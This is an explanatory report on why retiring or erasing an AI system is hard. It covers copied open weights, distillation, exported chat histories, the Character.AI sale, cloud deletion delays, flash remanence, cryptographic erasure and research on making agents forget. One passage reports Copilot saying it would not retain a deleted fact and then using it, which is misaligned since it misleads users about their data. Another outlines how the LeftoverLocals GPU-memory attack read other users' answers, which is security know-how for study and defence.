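Moonshot cannot recall its model as a carmaker recalls a car, by tracing most of the buyers and having garages replace the part. It has no complete list of the people who hold the model, since they can pass copies to each other. The file is a set of numbers that does not contact Moonshot when someone runs it, so Moonshot cannot disable a copy by refusing to renew a licence. Every copy is as good as the original. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and the developer persuaded 99% of them to delete it, 100 copies would remain,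 and any of their owners could post the model again.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again under their own names, which the release's permissive licence allowed. Others made compressed versions for smaller machines and fine-tuned versions for writing fiction. The withdrawal hardly affected people who wanted the model, but it removed the official page where Microsoft could have posted the test results or a warning.

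Removing a model from the main download sites may still be worthwhile. A model like K3.1 Pro needs expensive hardware, so many people will use it through a hosting company. A government can order hosting companies in its own country to stop offering it. That would cut off casual users, but not a well-equipped group with its own machines.

A developer that publishes weights and later announces a shutdown can truthfully claim only that it has withdrawn its own service. It made the effective decision when it published the weights, and it had to do so before it knew what would go wrong.

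### Distillation

A model's behaviour can also spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in a 2015 paper.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose that after "I would like to book a", the teacher gives "table" 70%, "room" 20% and "taxi" 10%, while the untrained student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Training adjusts the student to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* the student's:

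−Σ *p* ln *q* = −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.00

The lowest possible value is about 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Repeating this over millions of sentences gives the student much of the teacher's knowledge and style.

An outsider usually sees the teacher's words but not their probabilities. But across 1,000 answers to the same prompt, "table" would appear about 700 times, so a large collection of ordinary text gives nearly the same information. The hotel chain could collect that text through normal business. Storing 500,000 answers of about 300 words each would take roughly 1 GB, less than a hundredth of the size of the weights.

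Training one model on another's outputs can cost little. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $500. They then trained a small Meta model on these examples for about another $100 and called the result Alpaca. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples are still online, and anyone can train a new model on them.

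Distillation also happens on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, retiring those Claude models would not remove what other models had already learned from them.

Filtering out the dangerous material before training a student can fail, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared unless the teacher and student had started from the same or a very similar model, so it matters most within one company. If the invented operator shut down one of its 6 variants for bad behaviour,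 it should also check any other variant it had trained on that variant's output.

Most shutdown claims do not cover distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. Even the broad wording "the weights and any file made from them" does not clearly include a distilled model, because its developer used only those answers. An operator that has shut down a model because of a dangerous ability should also say that it does not know whether other models learned that ability from it. Encrypting a model does not prevent distillation. Samsung warns that any app with permission to use an encrypted model can also query it to attack it.

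### Exported histories and the retirement of GPT-4o

Users also hold copies, often by legal right. European data protection law entitles people to receive the personal data they have given a company in machine-readable form and to take it to a competitor. ChatGPT lets users download their whole history as a file. Anthropic offers new customers a prompt to paste into a rival assistant, which then writes out what it has stored about them, and they paste the answer into Claude.

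Suppose the user who booked the restaurant table exports her data to a second company a week before the invented operator shuts down. The second company now also has a record that she doesn't eat meat. The operator can delete her profile from its own memory store, but it may not know about that record, and she would have to ask the second company to remove it. She probably wants to keep it, so exports like hers are a problem only if the operator claims that every trace has gone.

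Some users try to carry over a personality as well as facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was warm and often flattering, and some people came to treat it as a friend or partner. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but after an outcry it restored access for paying users within days. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

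This withdrawal affected only one group of customers. Developers could still use GPT-4o, and a user with some technical skill could connect to it through the developer service, load an exported history and continue with the same model. A few days later, OpenAI removed from that service the version that most closely followed the model in ChatGPT.

Other users moved their companions to a different model. They collected old conversations, wrote a description of how the companion spoke and what it remembered, and gave that description to Claude, Gemini or an open model as standing instructions. The new companion had the user's history and could imitate the old one's phrases, but it lacked the habits GPT-4o had learned in training. Users disagreed about whether it was the same companion.

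A determined user could get closer by fine-tuning an open model on the export, which is distillation on a small scale. Someone who received 20 replies a day for two years has 14,600 examples, more than a quarter as many as Stanford used to train Alpaca. The fine-tuned model would learn only how GPT-4o spoke to that user, though that may be all the user wants.

An operator has no practical way to stop users from imitating a retired model by loading their exported conversations into another assistant, and in most cases it has no good reason to try. If the operator retired the model to save money, a private imitation harms no one else. The case is harder if the operator retired a persona because it encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves, since the exported conversations might teach another model to do the same. The operator could still give these users their records, which they may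 need for a complaint or for treatment, and explain the risk of loading them into another assistant.

### The sale of Character.AI

An operator that goes out of business may sell its system, along with its users' records, to someone who will keep it running. Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million held by people registered as minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists.

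A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million. It had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

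On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. They pointed out that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data and could resell it without telling anyone. Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy does not release a company from privacy law, and that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

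On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

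| Item | Under the announced terms |
|---|---|
| Brand, website, apps and AI models | Move to the buyer |
| Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories | Move to the buyer |
| Accounts of under-18 users and their data | Do not move |

The company denied that this was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said the information was moving with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, which benefits users who want their characters back. But this explanation addresses only part of the objection, because the attorneys general had also asked the court to exclude adults' sensitive chats.

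The attorneys general objected to the sale of chats that users had written as minors, but the company's statement excludes from the sale only the accounts of users who are currently under 18. Read literally, the statement lets the buyer have everything that a 19-year-old wrote at 16. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that Character.AI may have built its models from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If the company trained a model on children's chats and then leaves those chats out of the sale, the model's weights will still contain what it learned from them.

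None of the four end states describes this outcome, since the system continues under another owner. Yet a company that had sold its only copies of everything could claim erasure, because nobody could rebuild the system from what the company still held. An operator that claims a shutdown therefore has to name anyone it has transferred a copy to.

Character.AI has not announced what will happen to the under-18 accounts that remain. Deleting them would protect the children, but some of the chats could be evidence in claims against the company.

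## Erasing stored data in the cloud

An operator can delete its copies in rented cloud storage with one command, without the cooperation of any customer or phone owner, but the command usually removes only the operator's way of finding the data. The data itself can stay on a disk for months. Data that can still be recovered after deletion is called data remanence. In the invented deployment, it could affect the 24 copies of the weights, the 1,000,000 user profiles and every backup of either.

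### What happens after a delete command

Suppose the user who booked the restaurant table deletes her profile on 1 March 2027. The database adds a deletion marker to the record and leaves it out of later search results. The operator's staff can no longer see the profile, but all of it is still on the disk, including the line about meat.

Databases delete this way because it is fast. Google's Bigtable, for example, packs records into very large tables, and removing one record properly means rewriting the table around it. Google Cloud therefore does this rewriting at regular intervals, for many deleted records at once. In most of its products, the space that deleted data occupied becomes free, and the old bytes disappear only when new data overwrites them. (Databases that store a system's derived memories as lists of numbers often delay removal in a similar way.)

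The database also keeps replicas on other machines, perhaps in another region, and each one has to receive the deletion marker. If a replica is offline on 1 March and the others have discarded both the record and its marker by the time it reconnects, it may copy the profile back to them. To reduce this risk, databases keep markers for longer than a replica is likely to be offline.

Backups are the slowest copies to change. Operators rarely edit them because removing a single record from a huge file is slow and could damage the rest. A deleted profile therefore stays in a backup until the whole backup expires.

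### Google's deletion periods

Google Cloud publishes its deletion periods in a document that it last updated in May 2024.

| Stage | Published period |
|---|---|
| Marking the data for deletion | Usually immediate; the goal is 24 hours at most |
| Recovery period, in case the deletion was a mistake | Up to 30 days, depending on the service |
| Deletion from active systems | About two months after the request |
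| Expiry from Google's own backups | Within about six months (180 days) of the request |

Two months is normally enough for two major rounds of clean-up. The 180 days is a commitment that covers all the stages together.

Some of Google's shorter descriptions could mislead an operator writing a shutdown claim. According to Google Cloud's *User data deletion*, a deleted project and everything in it "cannot be recovered" after 30 days. That is true for the customer, but Google's backups may contain the data for another five months. One of Google Cloud's database products has a backup setting named "delete immediately", which keeps the backup for 72 hours.

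The operator's own schedule comes before Google's. Suppose the invented operator gives users 30 days to change their minds:

- Day 0 (1 March): the user deletes her profile, and the database hides it.
- Day 30 (31 March): the database purges the profile. That morning's backup ran before the purge, so it still contains the profile.
- Day 120 (29 June): that backup reaches the end of its 90 days and the operator's software deletes it.

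If the backup files are in Google Cloud, however, deleting one on day 120 only starts Google's deletion process. With a 30-day recovery period, the operator could still retrieve the file until 29 July. Google could take until 26 December to remove it from its own systems, 300 days after the user deleted her profile.

Erasure covers what the operator holds, so it is complete on 29 July, or on 29 June if the storage service has no recovery period. A careful operator would add that the provider may need until 26 December. The sample erasure claim could give 30 May only because that operator purged its live copies on 1 March and had no recovery period at either stage. Because the slowest provider determines the date, an operator that rents from several needs each one's periods in writing.

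### Flash drives and overwriting

An operator with its own disks might try to avoid the wait by overwriting a file with zeros before deleting it. This generally works on a magnetic hard disk, where the zeros replace the old data, but it is unreliable on the flash drives that most laptops and many servers now use.

A flash drive writes data in small units called pages, but it can erase only whole blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. To change one page, the drive writes the new version somewhere else and updates an internal map. Overwriting a page with zeros therefore puts the zeros in a new location and leaves the old page in place, beyond the reach of ordinary read commands.

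In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remains on a drive after attempts to erase it. In 2011 they filled 12 drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase the patterns, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly, using equipment that cost $1,000 to build.

| Method | What they could still read |
|---|---|
| Overwriting one file, by 13 published procedures | 4% to 75% of the file on internal drives |
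| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the deleted files on one drive |
| Overwriting the whole drive up to 20 times | Usually nothing after two passes, but about 1 GB on one drive after 20 |
| Applying a strong magnetic field | Everything, on all seven chips tested |
| Using the drive's built-in erase command | Nothing on four of the seven drives they could check |

The built-in command failed on three drives. Two of them erased properly only after a recent reset, and at other times they correctly reported that the command had failed. The third reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open the files.

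The failure rates of these 12 old drives are no guide to those of current ones. None of the 12 supported a newer command that erases every block containing user data, including blocks the user can't address, because the industry was still drafting that command. Many drives now encrypt everything they store and can erase it by destroying the key. Official advice has changed too. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) tell organisations to avoid overwriting a drive many times, and warn that overwriting flash drives may leave data exposed.

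Flash memory still works the same way, and owners of new drives still have to trust that the manufacturer implemented the erase command correctly. A cloud customer is in a weaker position because it cannot send that command. Its files share drives with other customers' files, and it doesn't know which drives hold its files.

### The NIST standard

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as SP 800-88, is the US standard for erasing storage media, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote its second revision, which NIST published on 26 September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. Their public draft from that July defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and it divides the methods by how much effort they defeat:

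- Clear protects against someone who uses the device's normal interface. Overwriting a hard disk or resetting an office printer to its factory state is enough.
- Purge protects against a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the device usable. Examples are a drive's dedicated erase commands and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data.
- Destroy gives the same protection and also makes the device useless, for instance by melting or burning it.

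The draft treats cloud storage as a distinct storage medium, which it calls "logical" or "virtual" storage. This storage can't be physically destroyed because it isn't a separate physical object, and customers can't purge the underlying disks because they have no access to them. Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for purging such storage.

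The revision also shifts the focus from hands-on decisions about particular media to running a sanitisation programme for a whole organisation, according to NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* announcement. For most techniques, it now refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, but it expands the guidance on cryptographic erasure.

The new version is less useful than the old one to an engineer who wants to know which command to send to a drive, but it is better for an operator that rents its storage, because whether that operator can erase its data depends on choices it makes long before the shutdown. For example, it has to turn on encryption before it stores the first profile and decide who will hold the keys.

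The draft also distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks whether the procedure ran to completion, usually using the tool's status report and any errors. Validation is a decision about whether the data is gone. If a shredder finishes normally but leaves pieces of an optical disc 50% larger than the company's rules allow, verification succeeds but validation fails.

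The drive that reported success in 2011 would also have passed verification. Finding the problem required examining the data still on the drive, and the draft does not require that kind of sampling unless the organisation's own rules do. Chandramouli and Hibbard instead advise asking vendors for assurance that their commands work. That is practical for a company retiring 10,000 drives, but it would not have caught the faulty drive if its manufacturer did not know about the fault.

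The draft recommends a certificate for each device with the model, serial number, method, tool and the names of the people who checked it. The invented operator could not fill in most of these fields for its cloud storage. For each key it destroyed, it could record the identifier, the files the key protected and the time of destruction. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that certificates for particular devices do not show that an organisation sanitised all of its devices. The operator therefore still has to compare its records with the inventory.

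### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key, without overwriting the data itself. As a small example, suppose a profile consists of the digits 4, 2 and 7, and the key is 9, 5 and 1. Adding each pair and dropping the tens gives 3, 7 and 8, which is what the disk stores. Anyone with the key can reverse the addition and recover the profile. Without the key, nobody can learn anything about the profile from 378, because for each of the 1,000 possible profiles, some key would produce 378.

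That key is as long as the data, which is impractical for a 140 GB file. Real systems use a short key, often 256 bits, for any amount of data. An attacker could in principle try every key, but there are about 10^77 of them, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. A flaw in the encryption method could make the attack much easier.

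Destroying a key typically takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting all 24 copies of the weights at 1 GB a second would take 56 minutes, even if the operator could reach the disks. Destroying the key also affects every backup that the operator encrypted with it. Google uses this technique for files deleted from Cloud Storage, its file storage service, so that deletion doesn't have to wait until new data overwrites the old blocks.

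Destroying the key erases the data only if the operator encrypted the data before storing it. If the operator stored readable profiles from January and turned on encryption in June, the earlier readable versions may still be in free space on some disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on key destruction in that case, or when nobody knows whether data was stored unencrypted.

The operator must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy held in safekeeping by a third party. This is harder if the keys are managed by ordinary software, which often stores them in files that other programs can read and copy. If the provider manages the keys, the operator has to trust that the provider destroyed them. Wei and colleagues had the same concern about self-encrypting drives. They thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers who had implemented erase commands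 incorrectly would delete keys properly, and they found no way to check by taking the drive apart.

Finally, there must be no readable copy anywhere else. A developer might have exported 500 profiles to a spreadsheet to investigate a fault, and that spreadsheet will stay readable even after the key is destroyed.

After destroying the key, the operator can catch some mistakes by restoring an old backup and trying to read it. If the backup is readable, the erasure has failed. If it isn't, the operator knows that its normal systems no longer have the key, though a copy might remain elsewhere, such as on an engineer's laptop.

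### A separate key for each user

The operator can encrypt each user's profile with its own key and erase one profile by destroying its key, whereas destroying a single key for the whole database would erase all 1,000,000. At 32 bytes each, a million keys take up only 32 MB. A master key encrypts the users' keys, so the operator can destroy one user's key when that user leaves, and destroy the master key to erase every profile when it shuts down the whole system.

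If the nightly backup includes the users' keys as well as their profiles, someone can restore both and unlock a deleted user's key with the master key, which still exists because the other 999,999 users need it. The operator should therefore store the keys separately and keep their backups for a shorter time, say seven days.

| Operator's choice | Last day on which someone could read the profile |
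|---|---|
| Wait for the backups to expire | Day 120 (29 June) |
| Destroy the key on day 30; keep key backups for 90 days | Day 120 (29 June) |
| Destroy the key on day 30; keep key backups for 7 days | Day 37 (7 April) |
| Destroy the key on day 0; keep key backups for 7 days | Day 7 (8 March) |

These dates assume that the storage services have no recovery period of their own. A key-management service may also impose a waiting period before it destroys a key, and the operator would have to add that time to these dates.

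The last option leaves the user only a week to change her mind. Keeping key backups for such a short time also puts other users' data at risk. If a software fault destroys 10,000 keys and nobody notices for eight days, the profiles they encrypted are lost, even though the operator has 90 days of profile backups.

Destroying a key shortens the wait for erasure only for data encrypted with that key. It does not affect the transcript on the user's phone, the booking in the restaurant's computer, or a session log that the operator encrypted with another key or not at all. It also does not exempt the operator from a legal hold, because destroying the key to records that a court has ordered the operator to keep is the same as destroying the records.

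The weights need a simpler arrangement, because the operator will normally want to erase a whole file. If the 24 copies are spread evenly across three regions, one key per region would let the operator erase eight copies at a time. For the sealed archive with five key holders, cryptographic erasure is complete once any three of them have destroyed their shares of the key.

### Weights and prompts in working memory

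Destroying a key has no effect on data that a computer has already decrypted, and a model's weights are readable in memory while the model runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that this is true even in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU but protects the GPU's memory by controlling who can read it. If one instance were still running after the operator destroyed every key, somebody could copy its complete weights to a disk. The operator should therefore end all instances before destroying the keys.

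Ending an instance frees its memory but doesn't necessarily clear it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast area for data in current use. The attack program allocated some local memory and copied out whatever was already there. The core of such a program can be less than ten lines long.

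In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Trail of Bits, the security company behind the research, reports testing 11 devices from seven manufacturers and finding the flaw in devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. On one large AMD GPU, the flaw leaked about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of code, or about 181 MB for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answers to another user almost word for word. The attacker identified the model from leaked pieces of its weights, then used a public copy of the same model to compute the answer from only the 4 KB of data that entered its last layer.

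Apple, Qualcomm and the chip designer Imagination had released fixes for some products by the time of the announcement, while AMD was still working on its response. Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI services, said its devices were not affected. The attacker's program also had to share the GPU with the victim's while the victim was using the model, so the attack was more a danger to users of a running service than a way to recover a system after its shutdown.

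*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the confidential-computing mode on some newer Nvidia GPUs, describes a step that erases sensitive data from the GPU's memory before anyone reuses it. Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing, so an operator that rents GPUs should find out whether its provider also erases memory between customers in the ordinary mode.

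The computer that controls the GPU can hold many more copies of what users typed. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested software that people use to run models on their own machines. They put a unique random code in each prompt, sent prompts from 12 users in turn to the same running program, and then searched its memory for the codes. They recovered 110 copies of text from 11 of the 12 users.

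Most of these copies were made as the software received each prompt, split it into parts and inserted it into a template, then released the memory without clearing it. Ibrahim and colleagues modified the program to wipe some of these areas and the key-value cache. Wiping the cache added less than 0.6% to the response time. The changes reduced the number of copies to 78 and the amount of recoverable text by 69%, but text from 11 of the 12 users remained. In a separate test, moving part of the model's work to a GPU didn't solve the problem either, because the main processor still handled the text.

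After the program ended, the searches found nothing. This supports ending every instance rather than trying to clean the memory of one that is still running. The searches covered only areas that belonged to the program, so they do not prove that the computer had overwritten the physical memory. Switching off the machine gives more assurance, because this kind of memory loses its contents without power. However, Wei and colleagues mention earlier attacks that recovered data from memory chips after power-down. The experiment used consumer software, so the numbers may differ for a large cloud service. An operator could run the same test on its own servers by planting random codes and searching for them.

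Some of this data also reaches the disk, where it survives a restart. Ibrahim and colleagues found their codes days later in a readable log where LM Studio, one of the two consumer programs they examined, saved prompts by default. After they changed one setting, new prompts no longer appeared in the log. They found no such copies from the other program, Ollama.

Saved key-value caches are harder to recognise as personal data because they consist of numbers. But when Ibrahim and colleagues loaded one user's saved conversation state into another user's session and asked the model to continue, it repeated the first user's secret code in 126 of 200 trials. The rate varied by model, from 50 out of 50 for two of them to 1 out of 50 for another. The operator should treat saved caches like transcripts, and either encrypt them with the user's key or delete them with the user's profile.

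Deleting only the sensitive part of a cache is not enough, because the model computes each entry from all the text before it. The entries after "I no longer eat meat" therefore reflect that sentence too. *KVEraser* (2026), which proposes a way to repair caches after such a removal, reports that cutting out the unwanted entries and reusing the rest can fail completely. To remove one remark, an operator should discard the whole cache and have the model compute a new one from the edited text.

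## Deleting memories and everything written from them

When a user asks an agent to forget something she told it, her message is rarely the only copy. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her agent her new door code, 74200. The same evening, the agent summarises the day's conversation and saves the code as a separate fact. The following week, it uses the summary to write an entry in her profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code survives in the summary, the fact and the profile entry.

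When a message arrives, memory software commonly searches its store for related entries, shows them to the model with the new message and a few recent ones, and saves what the model writes. Later searches can find those saved entries, so the model also writes new memories from earlier ones. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, a small model keeping the memory of five long conversations, with 2,795 messages in total, wrote 967 derived memories.

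### Wiping a store or removing one fact

An operator shutting down the whole system has the easier task. If it encrypted everything in the memory store, including summaries and search indexes, it can make all of it unreadable by destroying the master key, without needing to know which memory came from which message.

Removing one user or one fact from a store that stays in use is harder. Destroying a user's key works only if that key protects everything the system wrote from her messages, which may not be the case in a shared store. For example, an agent's weekly summary for a hotel's front desk may include one receptionist's remarks about her health but be encrypted with the whole team's key. To remove a single fact, the operator has to find and delete every copy without changing anything else. The operator may have to do this even after a shutdown, for instance if it moves users and their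 memories from the retired model to a new one.

### Deleted entries in a search index

Memory stores usually search by meaning. They convert each memory into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search index links each embedding to its neighbours. Removing an embedding would mean repairing those links, so many databases only mark it as deleted.

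Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what deletion leaves behind. They put 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 with its ordinary delete command. The database no longer returned those entries, but its files stayed the same size, and the team read all 500 deleted embeddings from them.

Software can often reconstruct part of a text from its embedding. A program called Vec2Text guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and revises the wording to bring the two closer. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these details were also recovered from 9 of 50 deleted records picked because their names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data.

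Vec2Text did much worse on real intensive-care notes, at first recovering almost nothing. It improved after the team trained it on medical text, so a thief could steal the files now and wait for better software.

When the team encrypted the embeddings and discarded the key, recovery fell to zero. Good encryption should achieve this, so the result is weak evidence of whether an operator would handle its keys properly. Copies made before the encryption also stay readable, and a key deleted from an ordinary SQLite database can remain in the file's free space. The proposed system gives each user a separate key, so an operator can discard one key to remove a user or every key to wipe the whole store. It doesn't find the summaries that a model wrote from a single deleted message.

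### Asking an agent to forget

Users often ask an AI system in conversation to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called BEMULA, which has 50 long simulated dialogues containing 135 such requests. Some requests cover a single fact, while others cover everything from a certain period or a whole category, such as all medical information.

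A system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly, so each dialogue has a second version with small talk in place of the requests to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could reveal that fact in the second version.

To pass, a system must also withhold the fact under five kinds of trick question, remain able to learn similar facts, and still answer questions about unrelated ones. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three models each. They also tested two of the models with the entire conversation in view. The best combination passed on 2 of 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed on none.

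A request fails if even one trick question succeeds or one unrelated fact is lost. On direct questions alone, the combinations scored between 7.1% and 53.6%. But even when a system appeared to have forgotten a fact, it often revealed it when asked a different question.

BEMULA tests conversational requests to remove particular facts, not an administrator's delete command. Several of the systems had no way to turn such a request into a deletion. The simplest one stored the request as another memory. LangMem could delete memories but sometimes removed too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. An administrator with direct access to the database could delete entries directly, but would still have to work out which ones to delete.

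Commercial assistants can fail in the same way. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's "Saved memories" and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, then referred to it in a later answer because the fact was still in the chat history. In a separate experiment, one model's accuracy on a set of facts rose from 89% to 95% after it was told to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests that accuracy may have risen because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions.

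### Tracking which messages a reply depends on

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages were in the model's context when it generated each reply. Suppose a user says in message 1 that she lives in Paris. Message 1 is in context when the model generates message 4, and message 4 is in context when it generates message 8. Message 8 may therefore reveal the city even if message 1 was no longer in context. When the user deletes message 1, DeLLM follows these links and deletes messages 4 and 8 as well.

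In an ordinary chat, this rule would delete far too much. Assistants normally show the model the most recent exchange, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting an early message would delete everything after it. DeLLM instead shows the model only the five stored messages most relevant to the new one, or fewer if not enough are relevant.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with 100 invented people, each described by ten facts. Before deletion, the models correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten. Afterwards, they answered 2.5% of those questions correctly with DeLLM, compared with at least 96% when an ordinary assistant was only asked to forget. With DeLLM, they still answered all the questions about the other facts.

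A simpler method deletes every message similar in meaning to the request. In a smaller test with 20 of these people, it matched DeLLM only when the search was so broad that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

DeLLM also addresses the removal of particular facts, but its definition of deletion requires only that the model can no longer see a message. An operator could meet this definition by marking the message as unavailable and leaving the text on the disk. DeLLM also doesn't connect a user's messages to each other. If a user wrote "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to the Seine", deleting the first message would leave the second in place.

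### Secrets that other messages reveal

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such leftover messages reveal. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 simulated histories, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. In one, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Other messages never state this, but together they reveal it by mentioning the contract, the firm's owner, a dinner with her husband, and his job.

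The team first deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything the system had written from it. They then tested whether the model could still answer a question about the secret, both when it used the system's normal search and when they gave it all the surviving evidence directly.

The table shows the results for one of the 20 combinations of memory system and model, which stored every message word for word.

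| Deleted | Recovered through normal search | Recovered from all surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The message stating the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Ten more messages chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% |

Across all 20 combinations, the model recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets from the surviving evidence after the first deletion and 39% to 76% after the second. An operator that only questioned the assistant would therefore overestimate how much information the deletions had removed.

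Removing the right two to five messages would have protected any one of the secrets, so ten deletions should have been enough. But the model chose from only 20 messages found by a search, and these included about half the evidence on average. In a smaller test, widening the search to 60 messages while still allowing ten deletions lowered recovery of the secrets by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

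The second kind of recovery is a severe test, since a real attacker would have to find the relevant messages among thousands. Zhang and colleagues also designed the histories to contain enough evidence for recovery, so the percentages don't show how often real conversations contain enough. Still, the results show a limit of every method that follows copies forward from a deleted message. The message about the dinner isn't a copy of anything, so a record of the sources the model used for each thing it wrote wouldn't lead to it.

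### Keys that follow the lineage

Ameur and colleagues propose a system called Linera that makes everything written from a forgotten message unreadable without having to find it. Linera encrypts each memory with its own key, and calculates the key of a derived memory from the keys of the memories it came from, called its parents:

key of derived memory = H(keys of all its parents, its own secret value)

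*H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The key of the summary depends on the key of Alice's message, and the key of the profile entry depends on the key of the summary. Once nobody can calculate the message's key, the other two can't be calculated either. This also applies to copies of the memories in old backups. The secret value in the formula lets Alice forget one wrong summary without losing the messages it was written from.

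The system must be able to delete one message's key while keeping all the others. Suppose a store has eight messages, numbered 0 to 7. The operator keeps one secret number. A one-way function calculates two more numbers from it, one for messages 0–3 and one for messages 4–7. Applying the function to each of these gives four numbers, and applying it to those gives the eight keys.

To delete message 5, the software keeps three numbers: the one for messages 0–3, the one for messages 6–7, and the key of message 4. It destroys the original secret and any other numbers that could produce message 5's key. The three it keeps can produce the other seven keys, but not that one. Cryptographers call this a puncture. In Linera, which can hold about four billion memories, each puncture adds at most 32 numbers of 40 bytes each to what the operator must store.

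The method depends on recording the right parents. Nobody can reliably tell which messages in a model's input influenced what it wrote, so Linera counts everything the model saw as a parent. If a memory doesn't descend from Alice's message under this rule, the model wrote it without seeing the message or anything written from it. The rule requires only a record of the model's input, not access to its internal workings. But the record must be complete, and it would miss anything a tool read from the memory store by another route.

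### What Linera guarantees

Ameur and colleagues define the guarantee as a game. An attacker picks two texts of equal length, such as two possible door codes, and the store secretly saves one of them. The attacker can add other memories, choose which memories those are derived from, and tell the store to forget memories. The attacker also sees every encrypted file ever written, including backups. Once the store has forgotten the secret text, or something it was derived from, the attacker receives the current keys and has to guess which text the store saved.

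If the probability of a correct guess is *P*, the attacker's advantage is |2*P* − 1|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The store is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has an advantage noticeably above 0. Ameur and colleagues prove that Linera meets this standard, assuming that its encryption and one-way functions are sound. A store with an unrelated key for each memory fails the standard, because the attacker can have the message deleted and then read the summary.

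The definition assumes that the attacker never gets the secret numbers from before the deletion. An operator that backs up those numbers must therefore destroy the old backups before relying on the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover:

- data in the machine's working memory at the moment of forgetting;
- the model's weights;
- copies that left the system earlier;
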